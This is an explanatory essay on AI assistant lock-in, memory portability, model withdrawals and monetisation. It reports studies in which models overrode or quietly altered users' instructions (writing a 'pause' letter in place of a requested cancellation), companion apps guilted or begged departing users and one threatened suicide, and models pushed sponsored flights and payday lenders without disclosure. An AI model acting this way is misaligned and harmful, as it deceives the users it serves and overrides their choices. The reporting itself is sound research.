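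A large market share does not show that users are locked in, meaning that they stay with a product they would otherwise leave. In the month before the survey, 86% of respondents had used ChatGPT and 77% had used Gemini, so at least 63% had used both. Many people whose main assistant is ChatGPT therefore know what Gemini is like. People also choose a different assistant when it suits a task better. Claude was the main assistant for a third of coding, nearly five times its overall share.

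People who mainly used Gemini were the least likely to split their tasks between assistants, at 38%, but they also reported the lowest switching costs, at 2.9 on a five-point scale. People who use only one assistant may simply be content with it.

Other findings are more consistent with lock-in. People who mainly use Claude rated habit lower as a reason for their choice than main users of other assistants did, but they still gave it 3.3 out of 5. Trying a rival is also an unfair comparison, because an assistant with two years of history with the translator will usually do better on her next job than one she has just started using, even if the new one would be better after a few months.

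Splitting tasks between assistants gives users limited protection against dependence. If someone writes code with Claude and letters to clients with ChatGPT, neither assistant has the history it needs to take over the other's work. In Emerson's terms, the user may still have no good alternative for either task.

Zou acknowledges that the survey cannot show whether users stay because an assistant fits the task or out of habit. A better test would be to offer a complete transfer of memory to a randomly chosen half of a large group of users, then compare how many in each half leave.

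Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* mentions that OpenAI's deal with the US Department of Defense had put some users off ChatGPT in early 2026. The software company YouMind reports on its blog that more than 2.5 million people pledged to cancel their subscriptions, and that Claude reached the top of the American App Store's chart of free apps on 1 March. These figures are second-hand, and some of those who pledged may not have cancelled. Those who did leave may have had the least to lose, and ChatGPT was still the main assistant for most users in June. But many people evidently thought they could leave at short notice, and Emerson expected this kind of collective threat to restrain a stronger party.

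### Asking the old assistant for its memories

The Japanese site Impress Watch reported that on 2 March 2026 Anthropic made it easier to import memories into Claude and opened Claude's memory to free users. The user pastes a prompt from Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* into her old assistant to request a list of everything it has stored about her, in her own words where possible, including her instructions, personal details, projects and corrections. She then copies the reply into Claude, which extracts the main points and saves them as separate entries that she can review.

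Google followed later that month. Its product manager Maryam Sanglaji acknowledged in *Make the switch* that starting again with an assistant that does not know you "can feel daunting". Gemini offers a similar prompt and can also import whole conversations. 9to5Google's *Gemini now lets you import chats and memory from other AI apps* explains that users download their history from ChatGPT or Claude as a ZIP file of up to 5 gigabytes, then upload it to Gemini, where they can continue old chats.

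Google at first did not offer the tools in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* and eWeek's *Google Launches Gemini Personalisation Features in the UK* later reported that Google was extending them there. Google was still advertising the tools in November in *ICYMI* (2026).

These tools probably make switching much easier for the translator. If importing her clients' preferences took ten minutes and checking them took fifty, switching would take her one hour instead of two, and her developer could overcharge her by only half as much. But a lot of information can be lost in the transfer.

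The old assistant may produce an incomplete list. Anthropic's prompt ends by telling it to confirm that it has listed everything, but a language model can wrongly confirm this. According to Engadget, the user must have had memory switched on in the old assistant, and someone who has only just enabled it should wait a few hours. The old assistant's developer also has no commercial reason to make the reply good.

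The new assistant may then discard part of what it receives. Anthropic describes imports as experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work, because its memory focuses on work. That would suit the translator, but the bus driver with the companion app would lose what he most wanted to keep.

Whole conversations are harder to move than memories. *換AI不用重教一次* (蘇, 2026), a guide for the Taiwanese magazine Business Next, found in September that full chat logs could not be transferred directly between Claude and ChatGPT. Moving memories from ChatGPT to Claude took two steps. Moving them from Claude to ChatGPT took six, including opening a file in a text editor to find a download link and having Claude condense hundreds of chats into a summary. Users could not export from Claude's phone apps, and ordinary members of a company account could not export at all.

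Switching to the market leader thus took more work than switching to two smaller rivals, which had built tools to attract its users. This fits the theory that a company with few customers gains more from easy switching than one with many. It also supports the view that competition can protect users, though either rival would have less reason to make switching easy if it became the leader.

Moving a chat history also risks privacy. Tech and Social Cohesion (2026) points out in *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* that the new company's terms, including its rules on training, apply to everything a user transfers. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* states that the company uses imported chats to improve its services and train its models. Zou estimates that the average user would pay $2.97 a month to avoid that, so a careless import could cancel part of the benefit of moving.

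A user may therefore want to transfer her conversations about a job search but not those about a health scare. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, has built a free program for this called Selective Memory. It searches an exported file for sensitive conversations, and the user decides which to keep or edit before she uploads anything. The program runs on her computer and doesn't send the file to anyone else, but she has to install the programming language Python and review the conversations one at a time. Few people will select what to transfer until developers build that choice into their own tools.

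### The right to a copy

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to obtain the personal data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable form and pass it to another company, but it doesn't guarantee that the new company's assistant will be able to use it. European regulators interpret this right as covering what a person typed but not what the company inferred about her. The translator could therefore demand her messages about a client who hates semicolons, but perhaps not a profile that the assistant had compiled from them.

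A separate right of access in the same law also covers such profiles, but the company does not have to supply them in a form that a rival can use. Dash, Das and colleagues (*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, 2026) studied the records that 80 people obtained from ChatGPT through this right. These records included traces of updates to ChatGPT's memory. A company normally has a month to answer a request, and a user may have to work without their client notes during that time.

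The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further and requires continuous, real-time portability, but only from very large companies and only for services the European Commission has designated. The United States has no general federal right of this kind, though some states, including California, let residents request a portable copy of their data.

None of these laws obliges the new company to accept the file, but a company that wants new customers will usually build an import tool anyway. Legislators have more reason to regulate the old company, which loses money when the export works well. A useful rule would cover the memory as well as the transcripts and require a common format. *AI & Data Portability*, by the non-profit Data Transfer Initiative, describes one such format, which covers messages, context and metadata. The same group's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (2025)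 proposes that companies exchanging data directly should vet each other's security, which would answer the worry that Skrmetti and Frazier raised about untrustworthy recipients.

The Data Transfer Initiative is not confident that companies will make users' data portable unprompted. Its *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) warns of a return to "trapping users in online services by their own data".

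Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* proposes a more thorough solution, in which each person controls a store of memory that any assistant can consult with permission. The translator could then switch assistants without moving anything. But she would depend on whoever ran the store, and she would need the same right to leave that company.

### Agents that do the moving

Portability rules may soon matter less, because an AI agent could do most of the work of moving. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that people mostly stay with a bank or a payroll system because it is a hassle to transfer records, change settings and update regular payments. Agents can do all of this, check the result, and run the old and new systems side by side until the new one works. Catalini and colleagues expect the effort of such moves to fall towards zero.

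The translator could tell her new assistant to log in to the old one, question it about every client and write up the answers. If she needed only ten minutes to look them over, her switching cost would be $5. Spread over a year, that would let the old assistant's developer charge her about 42 cents a month extra. Agents could also keep two assistants up to date at once, so she would never have to move everything in one go.

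Catalini and colleagues' forecast covers digital services in general and includes no data on assistants. Two things may slow the change they predict. First, they point out that companies can block an agent if the law treats it as automated traffic, but can hardly do so if the law treats it as the user it acts for. Second, a transfer of memory is harder to check than a transfer of payroll records. An employer soon finds out whether the staff got paid, but the translator might not discover until the third week that the information about semicolons never reached her new assistant.

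Even if their forecast came true, some lock-in would remain. A company could still hold context that the user cannot export, such as a record of past interactions that it has used to train a better model for her. Other people may also refuse to move, as when a firm's whole staff shares one assistant, and no agent can transfer the bus driver's attachment to his companion. If agents make everything else easy to transfer, developers will have more reason to keep what they know about a user in a form she cannot take with her. A portability rule that covered only transcripts would then leave out the information that kept her from switching.

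### When the old history gets in the way

A long memory is not always an advantage. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested how assistants respond when a user's new instruction contradicts the earlier conversation. A simulated executive spent ten rounds discussing with each of six models whether removing a senior employee called Alex had been right. The executive then changed course and asked for either an email offering Alex his job back or an announcement ruling out his return, depending on how the discussion had gone.

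The models produced what the executive wanted in 197 of 270 runs. GPT-5.5 did so every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 4 of 45 runs, mostly because it first asked the executive to explain or reconsider. When Yang gave five of the models the same instructions with no history, they complied in all 130 runs. The models had therefore resisted because of the earlier conversation, not because of a general objection to the task.

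In a second test, the model resisted less visibly. A founder talked through plans to list a company on the stock market, decided to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. The model wrote that email in only 9 of 90 responses. It withheld the email in 45, and in the other 36 it wrote one that announced a pause or a delay instead.

Yang then studied how people respond, using 360 participants and an assistant whose replies Yang had written in advance. Participants worked with it on a letter supporting a start-up, and later told it to write another cancelling their investment. When the assistant complied, 88% sent the cancellation. For 60 other participants, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change. Forty-five of them sent it, and 11 of those 45 said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. On average, these 60 participants felt no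 more pressure to change their minds than people whose assistant had complied.

An assistant that asks "are you sure?" may help its user, especially if, like the executive, she has given no reason for changing her mind. Rewriting the letter without telling her is much harder to defend. Yang tested only history within one conversation, so it is uncertain whether memories saved over months would have the same effect.

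If they do, importing every memory could carry an outdated picture of the user into her new assistant. To prevent this, the prompt 蘇 recommends for moving from Claude to ChatGPT puts contradictory or outdated information in a separate section, which ChatGPT is then told not to save. Users may also overestimate how much they would lose by leaving a memory behind. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants whose model remembered them did not find it any more helpful.

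The translator would still want her clients' preferences, because they are facts about other people that she would otherwise have to type again. Someone who has just changed careers may have much less to keep. He can get a fresh start with the same company by deleting his assistant's memory, but having less to keep also makes it easier for him to switch to another one.

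## What happens when a company changes or withdraws an assistant?

A translator who switches to a rival assistant can pick a quiet week and keep the old one until the new one works. If the company changes or withdraws her assistant, she may get no warning and have nothing to go back to. Companies have several times taken AI companions away from thousands of attached users, which researchers could hardly do as an experiment. Those cases offer some evidence of how much people depended on the product and how much say they had.

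### Replika's change of personality

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind the Replika app, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Luka had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It tightened its age checks. It also removed erotic role-play, a feature for paying subscribers, in every country, and companions that had flirted with their users now replied, "let's change the subject".

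Luka did not warn users, and many did not know why their companions had changed or for how long. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that reactions on Reddit were so strong that moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka let anyone who had joined before February restore their original companion.

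The researchers analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. After the change, posts rose from 93 to 374 a day, and negative posts from about 23 to 141 a day. The total number of posts containing phrases that suggested mental health problems rose from 4 before the change to 63 after it, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of posts. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, so many people were evidently protesting as customers, whether or not they were also grieving.

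The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after an ordinary Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates is likely to explain the rise. The software that labelled the posts was not always reliable. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that it had classed as sad and found explicit sadness in 65. In 40, the writer was sad about losing the companion altogether.

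In a separate survey, 120 Replika users imagined permanently losing various things. On a 100-point scale of how much they expected to mourn each loss, their Replika scored 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. They expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app as by losing Replika, so disappointment alone would be a poor measure of what a companion's users stand to lose.

### Soulmate's closure

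Soulmate, another companion app, shut down completely in September 2023. Scientific American reports that its users had only a few days' warning. There was no later version they could petition for.

Jaime Banks, a communication researcher, collected users' accounts of the closure, which Lai (2026) summarises in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. Users described the end as a deletion, a departure or a death, and how they coped depended on what they thought the companion was. Some saw it as a personality that could move to another service, and tried to "reincarnate" it there. Others felt that it existed only in that app, and mourned it as permanently dead. The first group could use a file of old conversations to recreate the companion, while for the second it would mainly be a keepsake.

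### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it also removed GPT-4o, until then ChatGPT's default model, from most accounts. It had advertised the new model but had not warned users that they would lose the old one. Within hours, thousands of users were protesting, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

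OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days and said it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", as TechRadar's *People are falling in love with ChatGPT, and that's a major problem* reports. Altman also promised plenty of notice if the company ever retired GPT-4o.

OpenAI ended the reprieve after six months. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, which amounted to hundreds of thousands of people. Two weeks is about half the notice that Oregon's medical board treats as normal when a doctor stops seeing a patient, and anyone who had relied on Altman's promise could reasonably have expected more notice. OpenAI said it had built GPT-4o's warmth into its newer models, but in Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal*, people with AI companions said the new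 models did not communicate in the same way.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the complaint that GPT-4o's successors were cold and concluded that they had not lost empathy. This does not make the complaint mistaken, because users attached to one model can still notice when an equally empathetic one replaces it. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, found that model updates could disrupt a companion's behaviour. Some users wrote standing instructions to keep its personality consistent.

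Lai and a second researcher read 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described practical dependence on it, such as work built around its particular behavior. About 6% expressed both. Many posts also objected to the loss of choice. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to".

Lai argues that taking away this choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest about users' rights. The evidence is only suggestive, because the study measured both the complaint and the protest by looking for particular words in the same posts, and someone who writes that a company took away her choice is likely to mention her rights as well. But a larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), also found that the protest was about more than affection. Of roughly 57,000 posts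 that the researchers could classify, 10% were mainly about users' rights and the governance of AI. Another theme was how OpenAI had managed the change, including how much notice it gave and the pace of retirement.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it promised users that the service would keep running while it looked for a buyer, but warned that the service would close if it received no suitable bid. Users could export their data or delete their accounts in the meantime. This was much better notice than Replika's or Soulmate's users had received, but the company also planned to sell its records of what users had told their characters.

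Users had little say in the sale, and the retired bus driver with the companion app would probably not have managed to object. On 5 November the company published a court notice, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), which gave people 13 days to object. An objection had to be in writing, comply with the bankruptcy rules, and reach both the court in Delaware and a list of lawyers, bankers and officials.

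In October, 39 states, Washington, D.C., and the federal official who oversees bankruptcies asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman to advise on the sale of Character.AI's user data. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026)). The states also set nine conditions for a sale, but the company's draft contract included none of them, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026).

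On 16 November, Character.AI signed a $10 million contract with Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the buyer was formed only a day before its bid. The contract called for a court order letting users' chats be transferred "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". The seller's privacy promises expired when the sale closed, and the buyer made none about what would happen afterwards (Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

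A coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed the sale of Character.AI's assets (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). The sale included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. According to Duncan's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the buyer would not have had to honour requests to delete data.

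Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with a bid of over $32 million. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), says that adults' data will move with the platform so that they can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or data. The states thus appear to have secured some protection for minors, but the court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December.

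Continuity and privacy conflict in this sale. An adult who wants to keep a character must let a new company hold the conversations, while a 17-year-old gets privacy but loses the account. Most of the conflict would be resolved if each adult had a clear choice between transfer, export and deletion before the sale closed. People who never opened the message offering that choice would be harder to provide for, because the company would have to either transfer their private conversations or delete their companions.

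### People who post and people who don't

De Freitas and other researchers later compared the Replika and GPT-5 updates, using 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each. Boles (2026) reports in the Harvard Gazette article *Chatbot attachment issues* that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% of those on Replika and 15% of those on ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". Users can therefore react strongly to changes even in assistants that are not sold as companions.

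These percentages describe posts, and nobody can convert them into a share of users. Lai's 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, while ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. People who did not mind the change had little reason to write about it. A forum can also become more negative without any individual becoming sadder. If 50 contented regulars keep posting and 200 angry newcomers join them, most posts will be negative even though the regulars feel the same. Traffic on Replika's forums quadrupled after the change, so this probably happened there to some extent.

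People who post in these forums may also exaggerate for an audience, and some of the worst affected may not post at all. A word such as "depressed" in a post is not a diagnosis. De Freitas told Boles that forum users may have fewer offline friends and would probably react more strongly than the average user.

Negative posts about Replika remained unusually common for nearly a month, but we can't tell from counts of posts whether people who lose an assistant usually recover quickly. That question matters most to the view that dependence creates duties. To answer it, researchers would need to question the same users before a change and again six months later.

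De Freitas and colleagues tested whether changes cause distress by asking 320 users of companion apps to imagine that, after an update, their companion had either stayed the same or turned cold and rejected them. Expected mourning averaged 8 points out of 100 in the first group and 51 in the second. When the imagined company offered to restore the original, the figure for the cold companion fell to 39. Offering to restore a companion that had not changed raised expected mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change.

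In a second experiment, people who imagined that their companion had become better at understanding language expected to mourn slightly more than people whose companion had not changed (21 points compared with 14). Expected mourning was 40 points if the upgraded companion could also be in love with more than 600 other users at once. Developers should therefore consider that a technically better model may still harm its users.

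### Withdrawals that disrupt work and travel

GPT-4o's removal also affected people who used it for work. One creative professional told OpenAI that losing the model without notice was "a huge blow to business". That user had learned how to get good results from GPT-4o and had to start again with another model. Another user, on a team account, still had no access after OpenAI restored the model for others. This kind of loss is probably temporary for most workers, since the software practitioners surveyed by de Souza Santos and colleagues mostly expected to be slower without AI, not helpless.

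Losing an assistant is more serious for a blind person who relies on it to cross a city. Microsoft's closure of Soundscape in 2023 closely resembles this case, though Soundscape was not a chatbot. It was an iPhone app that used directional sound to tell blind people what was around them. Microsoft stopped offering new downloads in January, let existing users keep the app until the end of June, and published the code so that others could build replacements, which they did. Six months' notice and a usable successor would also have spared most of GPT-4o's business users their trouble.

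### What a duty of continuity could require

Each of these cases suggests something that a duty of continuity might include.

| Measure | Whom it would have helped | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Several months' notice, with reasons | Replika users, who did not know why their companions had changed | Impossible in an emergency |
| Full export in a usable format | Soulmate users who tried to rebuild their companions elsewhere | Cheap, but little comfort to people who think the companion died with the app |
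| A wind-down period | Soulmate users, who had a few days to say goodbye | The company pays for computers and staff after it stops gaining customers |
| Continued access to the old model | GPT-4o users, for work or company | The cost per person rises as users leave |
| A choice before chats pass to a new owner | Character.AI's adult users | May lower the sale price, which leaves less for creditors |

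Developers have promised ordinary users few of these things. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also promises customers who build products on a model at least 60 days' notice before retiring it. Preserving the weights makes it possible to bring a model back, but users can't talk to the model while it is only in storage. OpenAI gave about three months' notice to businesses that used a version of GPT-4o in their own software, and two weeks' notice to people who talked to it in ChatGPT. Character.AI told subscribers only that it intended to notify them before any change that affected paid features.

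A company has some reason to notify businesses earlier than individual users, since businesses need time to test a replacement. But individual users like the bus driver also need time, and it costs almost nothing to send both notices on the same day.

Keeping an old model available costs more per user as people stop using it. Suppose a developer spends $2 million a year on reserved computers and staff to fix faults, however few people use the model. That comes to $4 each for 500,000 users and $400 each for 5,000. If the developer had to keep the model available permanently, everyone else would pay for a shrinking group of users. Requiring this only for a fixed period, perhaps a year, would limit the cost. After that, the developer could offer the model at a price that covered its costs, or let another company run it.

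Keeping an old model available for a long time may not be best for users either. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a forum summary of MIT Media Lab research, reports that people's distress depends less on the technical change than on how they interpret it. Users who think their companion still exists, trapped or censored by the company, may get stuck trying to restore it from old chats. This may be consistent with the experiment in which an offer to restore the original reduced mourning, because that offer was certain to work. Replika's users, by contrast, spent seven weeks not knowing whether their companions would return. If a company has decided to retire a model, giving users a firm date is probably kinder than hinting that it might come back.

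A wind-down could also help people become less dependent on an assistant. One woman who considered herself married to a companion on ChatGPT told Semafor that she was working with a therapist to cut her time with it from 15 hours a day to eight. Such a gradual reduction would hardly be possible in the few days that Soulmate gave its users.

### When the old model is unsafe

A company may want to withdraw a model because it has concluded that the model is dangerous. GPT-5 was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than GPT-4o, and the flattery was part of what some users missed. Users' protests are weak evidence that a model is good for them, just as high ratings were in Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude. By 2026 OpenAI also faced lawsuits over users' deaths. A rule requiring it to offer GPT-4o for another year could have forced it to supply a product it believed was hurting people.

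Any duty of continuity needs an exception for safety, much as a carmaker may recall a car without six months' notice. But a company could claim the exception whenever an old model became expensive. One safeguard would be to require the company to give a regulator its evidence of the danger and to restrict only the features and users that the evidence concerned. Luka had 20 days to satisfy the Italian authority, so it could not have given long notice in Italy. But the authority was concerned about minors, and its order covered only Italians' data. Luka could have kept the feature for verified adults elsewhere while it worked out a permanent solution. It restored the feature for existing users seven weeks later.

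A developer still has some of this duty in an emergency. If the bus driver's AI companion began encouraging him to harm himself, its developer should change it that night. The developer could still tell him the next morning what it had changed and why, let him keep his two years of conversations, and give him the number of someone to call.

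## Do companies use users' dependence against them?

A company that withdraws an assistant rarely profits from the distress it causes. It could profit much more from users who stay, by charging them extra, selling their attention to advertisers or making it awkward to leave. The case for a duty of loyalty is stronger if companies do this. If a developer has had power over its users for years and never used it against them, a legislator could reasonably ask what a new duty would prevent.

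The philosopher Philip Pettit would reply that the power is objectionable even if nobody abuses it. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will. A kind master may not interfere with his slave, but the slave still depends on the master staying kind and has to keep his favour. Pettit calls this domination. On his view, a clean record would not remove the objection in the retired bus driver's case, because the owners of his companion app could stop treating him well whenever they chose.

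Pettit accepts that a worker who can easily find another job is not at any employer's mercy. The same goes for an accountant who could change AI assistants in an afternoon, so his argument applies mainly to users who would find it hard to leave. It also favours enforceable rules and easier exit over a company's promise to behave well, because they reduce the company's discretion and a promise does not.

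People who find Pettit unpersuasive will want evidence, and they need to distinguish three findings that are often treated as one. A company has the capacity to exploit users if its product could keep them using it, or steer their choices, against their interests. It has an incentive to exploit them if doing so would make money. It actually exploits them only if it takes advantage of their dependence or trust for its own gain and at their expense.

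### How dependence makes money

A flat subscription rewards a developer for keeping customers, but not for keeping them talking. Someone who pays $20 a month costs the company more in computing if she chats for sixty hours rather than six. The most profitable subscriber hardly uses the product but can't bring herself to cancel. Message limits, in-app purchases and advertising do reward long conversations.

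*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a platform without competitors that sells both subscriptions and advertising. The company has to set the number of ads, the usage limits on each plan and the price of avoiding ads as a single decision. The capability that makes an assistant useful can also make its advertising more valuable. A developer that sells both therefore earns more from subscriptions and from ads when people bring more of their decisions to its assistant.

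Usage targets can have a similar effect. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it cared less about how long people spent in ChatGPT than about whether they had done what they came to do. It said it also tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful. But in the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, nearly a quarter of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, and such people might well return every day.

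A company can use users' dependence against them without anyone intending harm. Suppose it tests twenty versions of a companion and keeps the one that brings the most people back the next day, and that version pleads with users at bedtime. The company has selected the pleading, though nobody wrote it and perhaps nobody there has read it. Training on users' ratings can go wrong in the same way, because it strengthens whatever people approve of at the time, including flattery.

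### Saying goodbye to a companion

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular companion apps respond when a user leaves. The researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times on each app. Two of the researchers checked the replies for attempts to make the user stay.

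| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Carried advertising |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

Of the 1,000 replies not from Flourish, 374 were manipulative. In about a third of these, the companion suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it claimed that it would suffer, demanded an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss. In some, it described physically holding the user back.

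Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and it sold no premium extras. Its result shows that a companion need not behave like this. Advertising alone does not explain the differences among the other five apps, because those that carried it included the two with the highest rates and the one with the lowest.

Many people close an app without saying goodbye. In three other collections of chatbot data, the researchers found that users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations. If users of the five apps did so equally often, they would get a manipulative reply to a goodbye in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations. However, people said goodbye in more than half of the longest conversations, so the heaviest users are probably the most exposed.

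The tactics keep people talking, at least briefly. In an experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. After a neutral reply, they stayed for another 16 seconds on average. If the companion wrote that it existed solely for them and begged them not to leave, they stayed for 42 seconds. If it wrote, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages, compared with 0.23 after the neutral reply. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while the more forceful replies made people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to go, and many were being polite.

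Companies might avoid these tactics if they drove customers away. De Freitas and colleagues asked another 1,137 people to imagine receiving one of the replies and to rate, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 43 after the hint that the companion had one more thing to say, 70 after the begging and 74 after a companion grabbed the user's arm. The hint, which had held people longest, thus caused no detectable backlash, and a rival would win few customers by giving it up.

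These participants had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes, so they were hardly dependent on it. The hint worked equally well after five minutes. Guilt had no measurable effect, as the researchers had thought likely after such brief use. The experiments show that an app can keep people talking even when they feel no attachment to it. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for two years might find a plea to stay much harder to resist, or might have learned to ignore it.

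### Companions that claim to need their users

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied longer attachments by interviewing 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. Most used companion apps, but several had formed the relationship with a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude.

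Many of the companions claimed to have needs. When one man told his ChatGPT companion he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. A woman said her companion on another app repeatedly asked whether she really loved him. She came to think he might need company more than she did.

Some companions also suggested that nobody else understood the user. When one participant's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion said they might not grasp how much it meant to her, and promised to support her even if others did not. Another participant's companion objected to her real boyfriend and sent messages to her phone while she was visiting him, including "I could be better." In the most serious case, a Character.AI character threatened suicide when its user tried to end the relationship. The user told the researchers she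 was now afraid to try another.

In one account, a participant's AI companion would get angry and block her. Winning him back used up her daily free messages, and she then had to pay to continue the argument.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions are designed to hold on to their users, but their evidence is about what the companions wrote, not decisions at the companies. A language model trained on novels and online forums can write like a jealous lover without anyone telling it to. Another user had created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character in a book. The company may not have wanted the threat, though it ran the model that produced it. The study also had only sixteen volunteers, too few to show how common such behaviour is. Some replies were mixed. One Replika companion agreed that its user should go out and talk to people, then reminded her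 that until then she would always have it.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising is a newer source of income for general-purpose assistants. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that by the end of August the ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. By October they were available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Anthropic, by contrast, said in February that it would keep Claude free of ads.

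OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the company's rules for ads. Ads appear only to adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid one. OpenAI labels them, keeps them visually separate from ChatGPT's answers and does not let them influence those answers. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked an ad but cannot read anyone's chats. During the test, OpenAI would show no ads near topics such as health, mental health or politics. It chooses ads by the subject of the conversation, past chats and the ads a person has responded to before. Free users can refuse ads but then get fewer messages a day. MediaPost's *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format* reported that OpenAI's principles also rule out optimising for engagement.

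OpenAI separates ads from answers partly for engineering reasons. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that one system writes the reply and another finds the ad, so a fault in the ad system does not delay the reply. But the ad system also uses a language model to work out what the user wants over several messages, as *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes. The more people confide in ChatGPT, the better it can match ads to them. This need not harm them, and someone planning a dinner may be glad to hear of a grocery delivery service.

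### What happens when sponsors get into the answer

Several experiments have tested what assistants would do without a rule like OpenAI's. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models recommend flights for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour those airlines. Each model then had to choose between a sponsored flight and another that cost just over half as much.

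Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%). In another test, users had already chosen an airline. When Claude 4.5 Opus brought up a sponsored alternative, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time, so a low rate of sponsored recommendations doesn't guarantee disclosure.

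These models have since been replaced, and the researchers, not a developer, wrote the instructions. The experiment is therefore evidence of what models can be instructed to do. It also suggests that the booking agent would have needed little prompting to choose the traveller's hotel in Chicago as it did.

A simple defence is to ask for a neutral comparison table before asking for a recommendation. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight test with ten models whose weights are public and two older OpenAI models. When the user asked for the table first, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the public-weight models and from 53% to zero in the OpenAI models. The traveller could make a habit of this, but only if it occurred to her that her assistant might have a sponsor. When a user in financial trouble asked for help and the instructions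 named payday lenders as sponsors, the two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials. Maier and colleagues think that neither better-informed users nor price-comparison sites would solve this more serious problem.

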